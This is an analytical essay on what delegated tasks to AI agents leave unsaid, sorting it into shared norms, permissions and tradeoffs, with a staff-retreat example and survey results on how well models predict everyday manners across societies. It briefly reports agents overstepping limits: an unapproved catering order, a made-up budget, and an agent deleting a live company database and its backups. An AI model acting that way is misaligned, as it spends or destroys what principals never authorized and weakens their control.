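# Unstated norms, permissions and tradeoffs in tasks delegated to AI

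## What a delegated task leaves unsaid

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task for someone else by taking actions with tools, such as sending email, filling in a booking form or paying an invoice. The person or organisation that delegates the task is the principal, and the mandate is the objective they give the agent, along with any limits on it. Most mandates are short. A manager types a sentence or two, and the agent makes dozens of choices that the mandate does not settle.

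Computer scientists and lawyers both use "underspecification" for a gap or ambiguity that leaves an instruction open to more than one reading. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) treats underspecification as a problem that AI shares with the law on people who act for others, because in both fields nobody can practically list every constraint in advance.

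The unstated part of a mandate includes rules that nearly everyone follows, approvals that only the principal can give, and the principal's view of how much of one goal to give up for another. Whoever drafts the mandate has to decide which of these to write down. Judging an agent also requires deciding which of them it can supply for itself.

### One retreat, four mandates

Suppose a firm wants to hold a staff retreat for 40 people and gives the work to an agent. The firm could word the mandate in at least four ways.

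| | Wording | What the agent does | What it can commit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | "List three suitable venues" | Searches and compares | Nothing | An afternoon |
| M2 | "Book one" | Picks a venue and reserves it | The venue fee | A few days |
| M3 | "Organise the retreat" | Arranges venue, travel, meals, programme and invitations | The cost of the event and the time of 40 people | Two or three months |
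| M4 | "Run staff events for the year" | Decides which events to hold, and for whom, then organises each | A year's events budget | Twelve months |

The mandates differ in breadth, meaning how many goals, actions, resources, affected people and weeks each one covers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives a longer list of ways delegated tasks differ, including duration, resource requirements, how coarse the objective is and whether anyone can undo the result. It also argues that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. M2 is a shorter instruction than M1 but transfers more authority, because a manager can throw away M1's list of venues, while M2's booking may bind the firm.

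Even M1 leaves the word "suitable" open to interpretation. An agent that drops every hotel more than an hour from the office has weighed travel against price before the manager sees any names. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, argues more generally that a system that proposes the options and frames the tradeoffs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the formal right to sign off.

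M3 contains all three kinds of unstated content. One is a shared norm, a rule of conduct that nearly everyone in the relevant society expects others to follow unprompted. Here the norm is honesty. The agent is negotiating with a hotel, and a rival has quoted £7,000 for the same dates. The agent might well get a better price by claiming that the rival had quoted £6,000. The manager never wrote "do not lie to suppliers", because hardly anyone would think it needed writing.

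The hotel then offers the rooms on condition that the firm signs a contract by Friday and pays a non-refundable £2,000 deposit. One ordinary firm would be glad for the agent to sign and settle the matter, while another would want a director's signature on anything above £500. The agent can't tell from general standards of good conduct which firm it works for. It needs a permission, an authorization to do a particular thing, which the principal can give or withhold. Some permissions can be implied. Nobody could organise a retreat without writing to hotels, so M3 carries an implied permission to write to them. How far such implied permissions extend is an old question in agency law.

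Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* reports a real case close to M3. A student in Manchester had seven agents, with three human overseers, organising a tech networking event. One agent told the reporter that another had placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and had then lost its email access. The order was an out-of-authorization action, meaning an action outside what the principal permitted, whether or not it does harm. It may still have been sensible, since guests need food.

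The remaining item is the firm's exchange rate between money and travel time, or how much of one it would give up for a unit of the other. Say one hotel costs £6,000 and is two hours from the office, and another costs £8,000 and is one hour away. The nearer hotel saves 40 people an hour in each direction, 80 hours in all, for an extra £2,000, or £25 per hour saved. The firm should take the nearer hotel only if it would pay more than £25 to spare an employee an hour on a coach. Agents already run into this problem with groceries. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. They observe that an unstated rule such as getting the items at the best cost gives little guidance during a bird flu outbreak, when the agent has to weigh a high price against going without a staple.

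Plain facts go unsaid too, such as the date of the retreat or who doesn't eat meat, but an agent can find most of them by checking a calendar or asking a quick question. The danger is that the agent will make up what it doesn't know. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes a group of agents that organised a public event in San Francisco in 2025 with no money. One of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a budget and began looking for venues based on it. Another negotiated with a venue by email before learning that it would charge $7,500. The group ended up holding the event in a park, and 23 people came. Those models are old, and newer ones may be less prone to this, but people still leave out the budget as often as before.

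### Why no instruction lists everything

The manager could write a longer mandate, with a cap on spending, a two-hour limit on travel and a rule against deposits. That would help but still leave gaps, because an agent can satisfy every line of a specification and produce something useless. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a hypothetical agent that books a connecting flight exactly as specified, with one hour for the passenger to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger never said that the ticket had to be usable, but the note suggests that they could still dispute the purchase as unauthorized.

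Economists call an instruction that leaves nothing out a complete contingent contract. It specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, and it would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's objective. Nobody writes such a contract, for reasons that *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects from several decades of economics and legal scholarship. Most of them apply to the retreat with little adjustment. People cannot foresee every circumstance, and the manager does not think of a rail strike. Thinking and drafting take effort, and a manager who spends two days on the mandate could have organised the retreat in that time. Some things, such as a relaxed atmosphere, are hard to describe in terms that a third party could check. And people sometimes leave a matter open on purpose because they will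 know more later, as with the programme when half the staff have yet to reply.

A contract that looks complete may still have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably do not mean that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Reward functions, which score how good each of a learning system's actions is in each situation, may have gaps too. Designers will misspecify them, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

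LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, give a reason to doubt that the list gets shorter as drafters gain experience. Many neural networks compute a function made of linear pieces, so in principle one could rewrite such a network as a set of explicit rules, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers. They infer that approximating a principle like "do no harm", which people grasp intuitively, would take a rapidly growing set of rules as the range of possible actions widens. This is an argument by analogy, not based on a count of the rules in a real mandate. They also warn that an optimiser under explicit constraints tends to settle right on the edge of them, although the mathematics guarantees this only for certain simple problems. For example, given a two-hour limit on travel, an agent that minimises cost may well choose a hotel one hour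 and fifty-nine minutes away.

### The robot and the vase

People have always worked under incomplete instructions, and mostly it goes well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example borrowed from earlier research on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes. Later, a vase of water stands in its path. The robot has no reason to avoid the vase and knocks it over.

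Now the principal hires a person on the same terms, paying her per box and saying nothing about vases. She walks around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and one of them gives her a reason not to break it. If she did, she might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation with other employers or feel ashamed. The implied terms protect her too. She can assume that she need not finish the job if the principal locks her out of the building. Since both sides know that a shared set of rules will fill the gaps, they can keep the contract short. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) describes legal standards similarly, as a way for people to carry shared expectations into situations that nobody specified.

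Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that giving the machine a full list of norms would be as impossible as writing the complete contract. The boxes might hold equipment for trauma patients, and nobody may care about a vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients themselves may believe that breaking it will hurt their chances. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead want an agent that can work out a community's rules, whatever they are, and predict which actions people would condemn.

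The paper acknowledges a weakness in its argument. Penalties do much to keep the human carrier honest, and a robot has no wages or reputation to lose. The paper's substitute is a built-in loss for any action that the system predicts people would judge wrongful. The example is also dated in one respect, because its robot had only a reward function to go on, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing in which people walk around vases.

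The account deals well with the false quote to the hotel. A community's rule about lying in negotiations applies to the retreat whether or not the manager mentions it, and an agent that can read the community's rules can find this one.

### What law and custom leave to the parties

The deposit is a harder case. The agent can learn from law and custom that a signature binds the firm and that somebody with the power to bind it should agree, but not whether this firm agrees. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise this gap in the economic half of the same paper, where they write that when a contract does not cover a situation, "someone has to be given authority to decide". They draw on a theory, due largely to the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in which whoever owns an asset decides about its use in all the cases that the contract does not cover. The money for the retreat belongs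 to the firm, so under this theory the firm decides, but the theory does not indicate what the firm will decide.

The account more openly leaves out exchange rates, such as the rate at which someone would trade money for time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call learning a community's norms "a distinct research program" from learning human preferences, since a preference belongs to an individual and a norm emerges from a group. No community has a rule that saving an hour on a coach is worth £25, so that rate is a preference. But they also point out that some preferences are guesses at what others will approve of, so preferences and norms are not fully separate. For example, a firm might turn down a lavish hotel mainly because of how it would look.

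Custom may still reveal more about private bargains than the vase example suggests. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and large language models to predict it from the rest of the contract and a scenario in which the term would apply. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and the models 88%. About two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals, and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, and about 60% accurate when it was idiosyncratic, which was still better than every human group.

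Two parties had bargained over these terms, so the result is evidence against the view that custom covers only good manners. It applies only partly to delegated tasks. A contract gives the reader pages of evidence about one deal, and the models did worse when Arbel and Hoffman withheld it, whereas "organise the retreat" gives an agent only three words. Every hidden clause also had a right answer because the parties had signed it, but the manager may never have thought about deposits. Even if the agent correctly guesses that the manager would say yes, there is still the question of whether a correct guess entitles it to sign.

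### Two questions about the three kinds

The following sections are organised by shared norms, permissions and exchange rates, which is not a standard taxonomy. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a principal's immediate desires, final goals and "background desiderata", and adds autonomy and wellbeing. Background desiderata include both implicit standards and implicit preferences, so they could cover both norms and exchange rates. OpenAI's Model Spec sorts its defaults by what can override them. Context alone can override some (a user who wants a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing), while others require an explicit instruction.

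Those schemes suit a developer shaping one model for many users. For a single delegated task, it is more useful to ask whether the missing content would have to come from the surrounding society, the principal's permission, or the principal's priorities. Some items will be hard to place because they resemble two of these kinds, and classifying them takes tests.

Any of the three kinds could grow as the firm moves from M1 to M4, because a year of staff events brings the agent into contact with more people, contracts and competing goals than a list of three hotels does. Which kind grows fastest affects what the person drafting the mandate has to add. If it is norms, a wider mandate may need little extra text. If it is permissions, the firm needs a longer schedule of approvals. If it is exchange rates, the firm needs a way to state its priorities, perhaps including some it has never worked out.

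The other question is which of the three (norms, permissions or tradeoffs) a capable model can infer without asking. An agent can send its manager an information request, which asks for a missing fact or preference, or a permission request, which asks for approval of an action whose details are already known. If it sends too many of either, the manager might as well do the job, but if it sends too few, the firm may lose a deposit. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that, in matters of ethics and values, "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make", and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more agentic. The same limit may not apply to a firm's view of coach journeys or its willingness to lose £2,000, and the contract experiment gives some reason to think that a good reader can infer more than the principal expects.

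## Sorting unstated content into norms, permissions and tradeoffs

Three questions will sort most unstated items into norms, permissions and tradeoffs. They work best on a single act or choice, such as signing the hotel's contract by Friday. "Dealing with the hotel" is too broad because it involves all three.

### Three questions to ask of an item

Unstated content can be sorted by who could change the answer, society or the particular principal. If the manager wrote "feel free to bluff about the other quotes", an agent that invented quotes would still be lying to the hotel. That would change only if people in general came to accept invented quotes as part of bargaining. The firm alone can settle the question of the deposit with a one-line instruction.

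One test for unstated content is whether a competent stranger who knows nothing about the principal would get it right. An experienced events organiser sent by an agency with the mandate but no briefing would know not to invent quotes and that she may write to hotels. She wouldn't know that this firm wants a director's signature on anything above £500. She could still rule out absurd tradeoffs without asking. If a hotel cost £2,000 more and saved each of 40 people one minute in each direction, the firm would be paying £1,500 per hour saved, and she would turn it down. If the figure were £25 per hour, she could only guess whether the firm would consider it worthwhile.

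A principal who says "yes" may be giving permission or only stating a preference. "Yes, sign it" changes what the agent may do, while "Yes, I'd rather be nearer the office" describes something that was already true, and the agent was free to choose the nearer hotel anyway. If it is unclear which kind of "yes" applies, one test is whether the principal would have a complaint if the agent had guessed correctly without asking. A manager who gets the hotel she would have picked has no complaint, but a manager who finds her firm bound by a contract does, even if she would have agreed to it.

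The question about whose word counts identifies the norms, and the question about "yes" separates permissions from tradeoffs. The stranger test shows how much of the answer an agent could supply from general knowledge, whether the item is a norm, a permission or a tradeoff.

| Unstated item in M3 | Whose word could change the answer? | Would a stranger get it right? | What would the manager's "yes" do? | Kind |
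|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming that a rival quoted £6,000 when it quoted £7,000 | Society's | Yes | Nothing, since it would still be a lie | Shared norm |
| Telling the losing hotels to release the rooms they are holding | Society's | Yes | Nothing, since the agent owes them this anyway | Shared norm |
| Writing to hotels for prices | The firm's | Yes | Confirm what the task already allowed | Implied permission |
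| Signing a contract with a non-refundable £2,000 deposit | The firm's | No | Make it allowed | Permission |
| Reading 40 people's calendars to find a date | Mainly the firm's | Not reliably | Make it allowed, within privacy law | Permission |
| Telling a hotel the most that the firm would pay | The firm's | Yes, she would keep it quiet | Make it allowed | Permission, withheld by default |
| Paying £2,000 more to save 80 hours of travel | The firm's | Only at the extremes | Report a preference | Exchange rate |
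| Giving up a training session for a free afternoon | The firm's | No | Report a preference | Exchange rate |
| Telling the hotel about an employee's medical condition | Society's and the employee's | Mostly | Too little without the employee's agreement | Norm, plus a permission the employee holds |
| Deleting guest lists from earlier retreats | Society's and the firm's | In part | Allow it, without making it safe | All three |

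Writing to hotels and revealing the firm's top price are both up to the firm, but by custom a stranger would assume that she may write to hotels and may not reveal the price. The firm could forbid the letters, or decide to be open about its budget, without wronging anybody. Passing the stranger test therefore doesn't make something a norm.

The medical condition is harder because permission has to come from the employee, not the manager. An employee who writes "severe nut allergy" on the retreat's reply form has plainly agreed to the kitchen knowing, but one who told the personnel department about an eating disorder in confidence has not, and the manager can't agree on that employee's behalf. Similarly, if the firm requires a director's signature on contracts above £500, the manager can't approve the deposit alone.

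### Splitting a mixed item

Suppose the events folder is nearly full and the agent could make room by deleting guest lists from the last six retreats. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) use a similar request, "Delete old documents to free up space", in *Implicit Intelligence*, a test of whether agents meet requirements that users leave unsaid. They point out that the request implicitly excludes active projects and files without backups, and that an agent that deletes the largest old files to free the most space may destroy irreplaceable work.

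A reader can split such an item by assuming that two of its parts are settled and checking whether a problem remains. Suppose the manager has allowed the agent to delete anything in the folder, and everyone would like it tidier. Deleting the lists could still be careless if no copy exists, because it would break the norm of checking before destroying something that nobody can recover.

Even if a backup makes the loss reversible and everyone still wants a tidier folder, an agent organising a retreat lacks permission to clear out the firm's records. Deleting them isn't an obvious part of its task, and the manager may be annoyed to find them gone.

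Finally, even if there is a backup and the manager has agreed to the clear-out, the agent still faces a tradeoff between tidiness and risk. It has to decide whether a tidier folder, with fewer old phone numbers and allergy details in it, is worth the small chance that somebody will want the 2023 list and spend an hour restoring it.

The agent can check for a backup without being told, but permission to delete the lists has to come from the firm, either in the mandate or in reply to a request. The exchange rate hardly matters when the worst outcome is a lost hour, but it would matter a lot if the lists were evidence in a dispute. The agent may also be able to archive the lists instead of deleting them, which removes the danger of irreversible loss. The manager can authorize this in advance with a line such as "you may archive files in the events folder but not delete them".

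Sorting unstated content also shows that a short reply may cover only part of it. A manager who answers "fine, delete them" has given permission, but she has probably assumed that the agent already looked for a backup, so the agent should still check for one first.

### How other researchers divide the same content

Several research groups have published their own divisions, mostly to build tests. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in a task into goal, context and constraint. The goal is the intended final state and deliverables, and context is the inputs and operating information the agent needs. Constraints include permitted actions, access and approval rules, and requirements to preserve things. *AM-BENCH* then makes each of these either ambiguous or missing. In M1, the word "suitable" makes the goal ambiguous, and M3 is missing a constraint because it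 doesn't mention deposits.

That distinction is useful for drafting, but "constraint" merges norms with permissions. It would cover both a rule that a director must approve contracts and a rule against destroying the only copy of a record. When an agent breaks an unstated constraint, the score can't show whether it lacked ordinary prudence or didn't know an approval rule that no stranger could have guessed. This difference matters because Huang and colleagues find that agents comply less when constraints are unclear but may still finish the job. Tradeoffs have no separate category. They could be included in the goal, but the benchmark uses tasks with checkable outcomes, which leaves little room for a principal who would accept either hotel at the right price.

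In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test agents that maintain software and servers. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, varies how clearly an instruction conveys the action, the object and the environment. These three factors come from an access control model by NIST, the US standards agency, in which a system decides whether to authorize a request based on who is asking, what they want to do, what they want to do it to, and where. The benchmark doesn't vary who is asking, because it is always the user's authorized agent.

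All of these are details of a permission, so the scheme is more a way of subdividing permissions than an alternative to the three kinds. It makes a good checklist for anyone writing a permission. "You may delete old files" names only an action. "You may delete guest lists from before 2024 in the events team's own folder" also gives the object and the environment. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly working on a task in a test environment instead acted on the live systems and deleted the company's database and backups.

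In the environment category, Ji and colleagues contrast a contained, low-impact setting with a shared one where mistakes spread and nobody can undo them. A person would take more care in the shared setting even with full authority, so the category still measures a norm of caution as well as permission. The tasks don't test tradeoffs, because each has a single correct safe action.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter sort requests by what goes wrong when an agent takes them literally. Their categories are implicit reasoning, catastrophic risk, privacy and security, and accessibility. The request to delete old documents comes under catastrophic risk, so that category contains all three parts of the guest-list problem. Privacy and security includes a request to forward a project's emails to a new vendor, where the agent should first remove internal comments about pricing. Sharing those comments would be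 like telling a hotel the firm's top price, which the firm may choose to allow. An employee's medical details would also come under privacy, but the firm can't simply waive the employee's interest in keeping them private.

Accessibility combines a norm with a fact. Nearly everyone would agree that the retreat should suit a colleague who uses a wheelchair, but the agent has to find out that there is such a colleague. The scenarios include tradeoffs only where one answer is much better than the other. For example, somebody who turns on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may still want emergency contacts to get through. The tradeoffs are this one-sided partly because two independent experts checked that each scenario rested on shared expectations and not on its author's own habits. That rule is sensible for a fair test, but it also tends to remove preferences peculiar to one firm.

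The closest match to the question of who can decide what comes from software design. In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical, regulatory, institutional and normative constraints on AI systems. Institutional constraints include an organisation's roles, procedures and approved sources, while normative ones come from professional judgement and accepted practice. In case studies of educational assessment, healthcare and predicting financial distress, Xu and colleagues observed that human experts could change only the institutional constraints. This gives some independent support for separating what an organisation can decide from what it can't, but there were only three case studies, and they also expect professional judgement to evolve.

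Their institutional category combines permissions with everything else an organisation decides about its work. They handle tradeoffs separately, by distinguishing hard constraints, which a system must satisfy, from soft ones, which it may balance against other considerations. If the cost of a hotel is called a soft constraint, an agent knows that it can trade money for travel time, but not at what rate.

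### What the developers' documents tell models to do

In the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. They also set a higher standard of honesty than the ordinary one. A human organiser might tell a hotel that wasn't chosen that everyone had loved the place, but they don't want Claude to tell even a white lie like that. So with Claude, the question of whose word could change things has a third answer, the developer, which has ruled out the white lie even though custom would excuse it and the manager might ask for it.

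In the constitution's example of an unstated background standard, a user probably wants Claude to keep to the programming language they are already using. A competent stranger could work this out from the user's files, much as an agent could copy the style of last year's invitations.

On permissions, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to fix it that way. If it notices other bugs, it should point them out without necessarily fixing them. An agent following this approach might report that a firm's event insurance has lapsed without buying a new policy. Askell and Carlsmith also hold unrequested acts to a higher standard than instructed ones. They consider a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments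 unprompted more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. They still don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when someone asks for them.

The constitution offers less guidance on how much of one thing to trade for another, since no developer could write down what an hour on a coach is worth to a particular firm. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of what its principals want, balance the considerations and ask when their wishes are genuinely ambiguous, though Askell and Carlsmith also count unnecessary questions on simple tasks as a fault.

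OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values so they can use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation. The revised spec's five main values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms. The false quote would come under honesty, and releasing the unwanted rooms would come under care.

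For permissions, OpenAI relies on an agreed scope for the agent's work and on control of side effects. In an earlier edition, OpenAI (2025) listed staying within bounds and controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors. OpenAI later said that agents should fill in the details of underspecified instructions themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes one way to set the scope, in which users give dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, goals and define what they can do on their own. A firm that did the same for M3 would write a schedule of approvals alongside the instruction to organise the retreat.

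The October revision also changed who can relax the rule on side effects. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that "control and communicate side effects" used to be a root-level principle, which only the Model Spec itself can set, and is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. The rule therefore moved from something like a fixed norm towards a default that the principal can lift. Letting the user override it suits the guest lists, which belong to the firm, but would be a poor fit for side effects on the hotel, where the agent would need the Spec's other rules on harm. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference. Under the revised Spec, a model also should not get around a prohibition by delegating the act, so an agent without authority to sign the contract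 couldn't have another agent sign it.

For preferences, the revision adds a subsection on using past conversations, memories and other context. Mowshowitz summarizes it as saying that a model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of the request. Last year's choice of a nearer hotel is therefore evidence of how the firm weighs price against distance, but it shouldn't outweigh a line in this year's mandate about keeping costs down.

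### The objection that it is all about what the principal wants

A critic might accept every row of the table and still say there is only one kind of unstated content. The manager wants an agent that protects the firm's reputation with suppliers, signs what she would sign and picks the hotel she would pick. On this view, norms, permissions and exchange rates are all facts about what the principal wants, and an agent that could predict her wants well enough would not need to sort them. The critic can point to the constitution, which puts implicit standards and preferences under one heading, and to language models' success at predicting hidden contract terms.

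This view runs into trouble when the manager does want the false quote, because an agent that only predicts and serves her wants will lie for her. The critic could reply that she wouldn't want it on reflection, but some managers still would, because it saves £1,000. Or the critic could count what everyone affected wants, including the hotel. That might give the right answer, but the answer would no longer depend only on what the principal wants. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to from third parties whose interests it should give weight to. The norm against lying to the hotel applies to the agent whatever the manager wants.

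Permissions raise a separate problem, because a permission doesn't exist until someone gives it. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that the manager would approve the deposit, and signs on Thursday without asking. On Friday she says she would have agreed, but nobody had authorized the signature when the agent signed. If the agent had asked, she might have wanted to change a clause, or mentioned that the directors were about to postpone the retreat. The revised Model Spec makes the same distinction in a passage, quoted by Mowshowitz, about users who might come to regret a choice. The model should help the user reflect, and should not treat a prediction of what they might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

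Implied permissions also come from something the manager did, not from a prediction of what she would want. Nobody told the agent that it could write to hotels, but she delegated a task that can't go ahead without those letters. Theorists of consent disagree about how far, if at all, a hypothetical "yes" can stand in for a real one.

The critic's objection is stronger for the £500 signature limit. The firm presumably chose it by weighing the nuisance of approvals against the risk of bad contracts, so it began as a tradeoff. But once the limit is in force, an agent that finds a £600 bargain can't skip the signature by showing that the bargain is worth more than the delay. The firm set the limit so that nobody would redo that calculation for each purchase.

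The objection is right only about tradeoffs. Whether saving £25 is worth an hour on a coach depends on what the firm wants, and an agent already authorized to choose the hotel can act on a good guess without further approval.

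## Which shared norms a model already knows

The manager can leave a shared norm out of the mandate if the agent already knows it and will follow it while working. Researchers have measured in some detail how well models know shared norms, mostly using everyday manners, such as whether it is acceptable to eat on a bus. Manners matter less than the rule against inventing a rival's quote, but they are also unwritten, and a survey can establish what people think of them.

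### Predicting manners in one society

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 people in the United States. The researchers paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing, cursing and talking on the phone, with 15 situations, such as a church, a bus and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario had about 40 ratings.

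Strimling and colleagues then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating that US respondents would give each scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of the variance in the human averages and were off by 0.68 points on average. The researchers also measured how far each participant's own ratings were from the averages, and GPT-4.5 came closer than all 555 participants. Participants could only give whole numbers, but when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates too, it still came closer than 553 of them.

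Three models from later in 2025 did nearly as well.

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, whole numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 explained slightly more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91%), and Claude Sonnet 4 explained the least (82%).

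The comparison favours the models, because they predicted an average while the participants gave their own ratings. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus counts as inaccurate if most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness report what they take the common standard to be, more than their personal taste. The same group later ran a fairer test, reported in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), in which 320 people estimated the average American rating, as the models did. The six models clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if a behaviour had to be either right or wrong.

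The models share many of their mistakes. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while the human average was 6.4, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people interpreted this as reading a hymn book and the models interpreted it as reading a novel. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too low, although it is the politest way to talk there. They rated kissing too high, perhaps because films and novels make it look more acceptable than it is.

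This makes a second model a poor check on the first. In the follow-up test, averaging several models' estimates produced little improvement. Averaging people's estimates helped a lot, because different people make different mistakes. Combining people with models worked best. A manager who doubts that the agent understands a custom would do better to ask a few colleagues than another AI system.

### How much agreement an average can hide

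A model can predict an average well even when people disagree about the behaviour. The median standard error in the American survey was 0.32 points. With about 40 ratings per scenario, this implies that individual ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points on the ten-point scale, so one American might well give a behaviour a 4 and another an 8. The standard errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.53, which means people were almost unanimous on some scenarios and badly split on others.

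Only the near-unanimous scenarios involve shared norms in the strict sense. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) also found in *Whose Norms?* that people in the same country disagree, so no single label captures a national norm. In their data, country and situation shifted judgments more than the age or gender of the people involved.

For the retreat, the models' skill at estimating average opinion is most useful where most people agree. Hardly anyone would defend keeping three hotels' rooms on hold after booking a fourth. But if the agent relies on a correct estimate of average opinion to decide whether it may phone a hotel's manager on a Sunday, its decision might still annoy a third of people.

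### Differences between societies

The American results do not show that models know how manners differ between countries. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, using a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant. They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the name of each society and asked for each scenario's average rating there, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

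All four models underestimated how much societies differ. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues compared how much the models' estimates and the survey averages varied across societies. The estimates varied less than half as much as the survey averages, with ratios from 0.43 to 0.49.

The models were also poor at identifying which societies were strict. The correlation between estimated and surveyed ratings across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Correcting for noise in the survey and the models' answers raised the range only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

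Within a single society, however, the correlation across scenarios was 0.83 to 0.87. These results are compatible because much of what people find rude is the same in most places. A model that predicted only the worldwide average for each scenario would still rank behaviours fairly well within most societies, but its predictions would be the same for every society. The four models do only somewhat better than that.

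When nearly everyone is said to share a norm, it therefore matters to a delegator which society those people belong to. A model can predict well what people generally consider rude but miss where a local rule differs. How well it does compared with local people also varies widely between societies. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the society's averages than 82% of respondents in the average society, but only 17% in the society where it did worst. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 46% and 2%.

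The weakness varies by behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for bargaining, 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. The order was nearly the same for the other models. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, giving models more text to learn from, but they call this provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours. For the retreat, an agent may thus know that couples shouldn't kiss in the hotel lobby but not whether the hotel expects guests to haggle.

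M3 doesn't mention a country. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave answers that most closely matched the ones they had given for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second. The default answers resembled each model's idea of Americans, but they were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey.

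Naming the country in a prompt is worth doing but isn't enough, since the models' weak results across societies came from prompts that named it. Prompts in the local language raised the average correlation modestly, by 0.04 to 0.12. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful test because respondents in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the differences between the two countries, in either English or Arabic.

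Models may also lag behind changes in customs. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate the ratings people would have given twenty years earlier, and compared the implied changes with two real surveys. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios, and the other three models for between 46% and 52%. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56%.

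The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students, although asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its answers. Independent work on moral norms reached a similar result. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of these norms in 48 nations with survey data from 90,802 people. It found that the models were more accurate for Western societies and stereotyped others, especially in the Middle East.

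Newer models may do better, but these data give little reason to expect it. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, although the two weren't tested under the same conditions, since GPT-5 reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not. Eriksson and colleagues used later models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to help prepare the paper but did not test them.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

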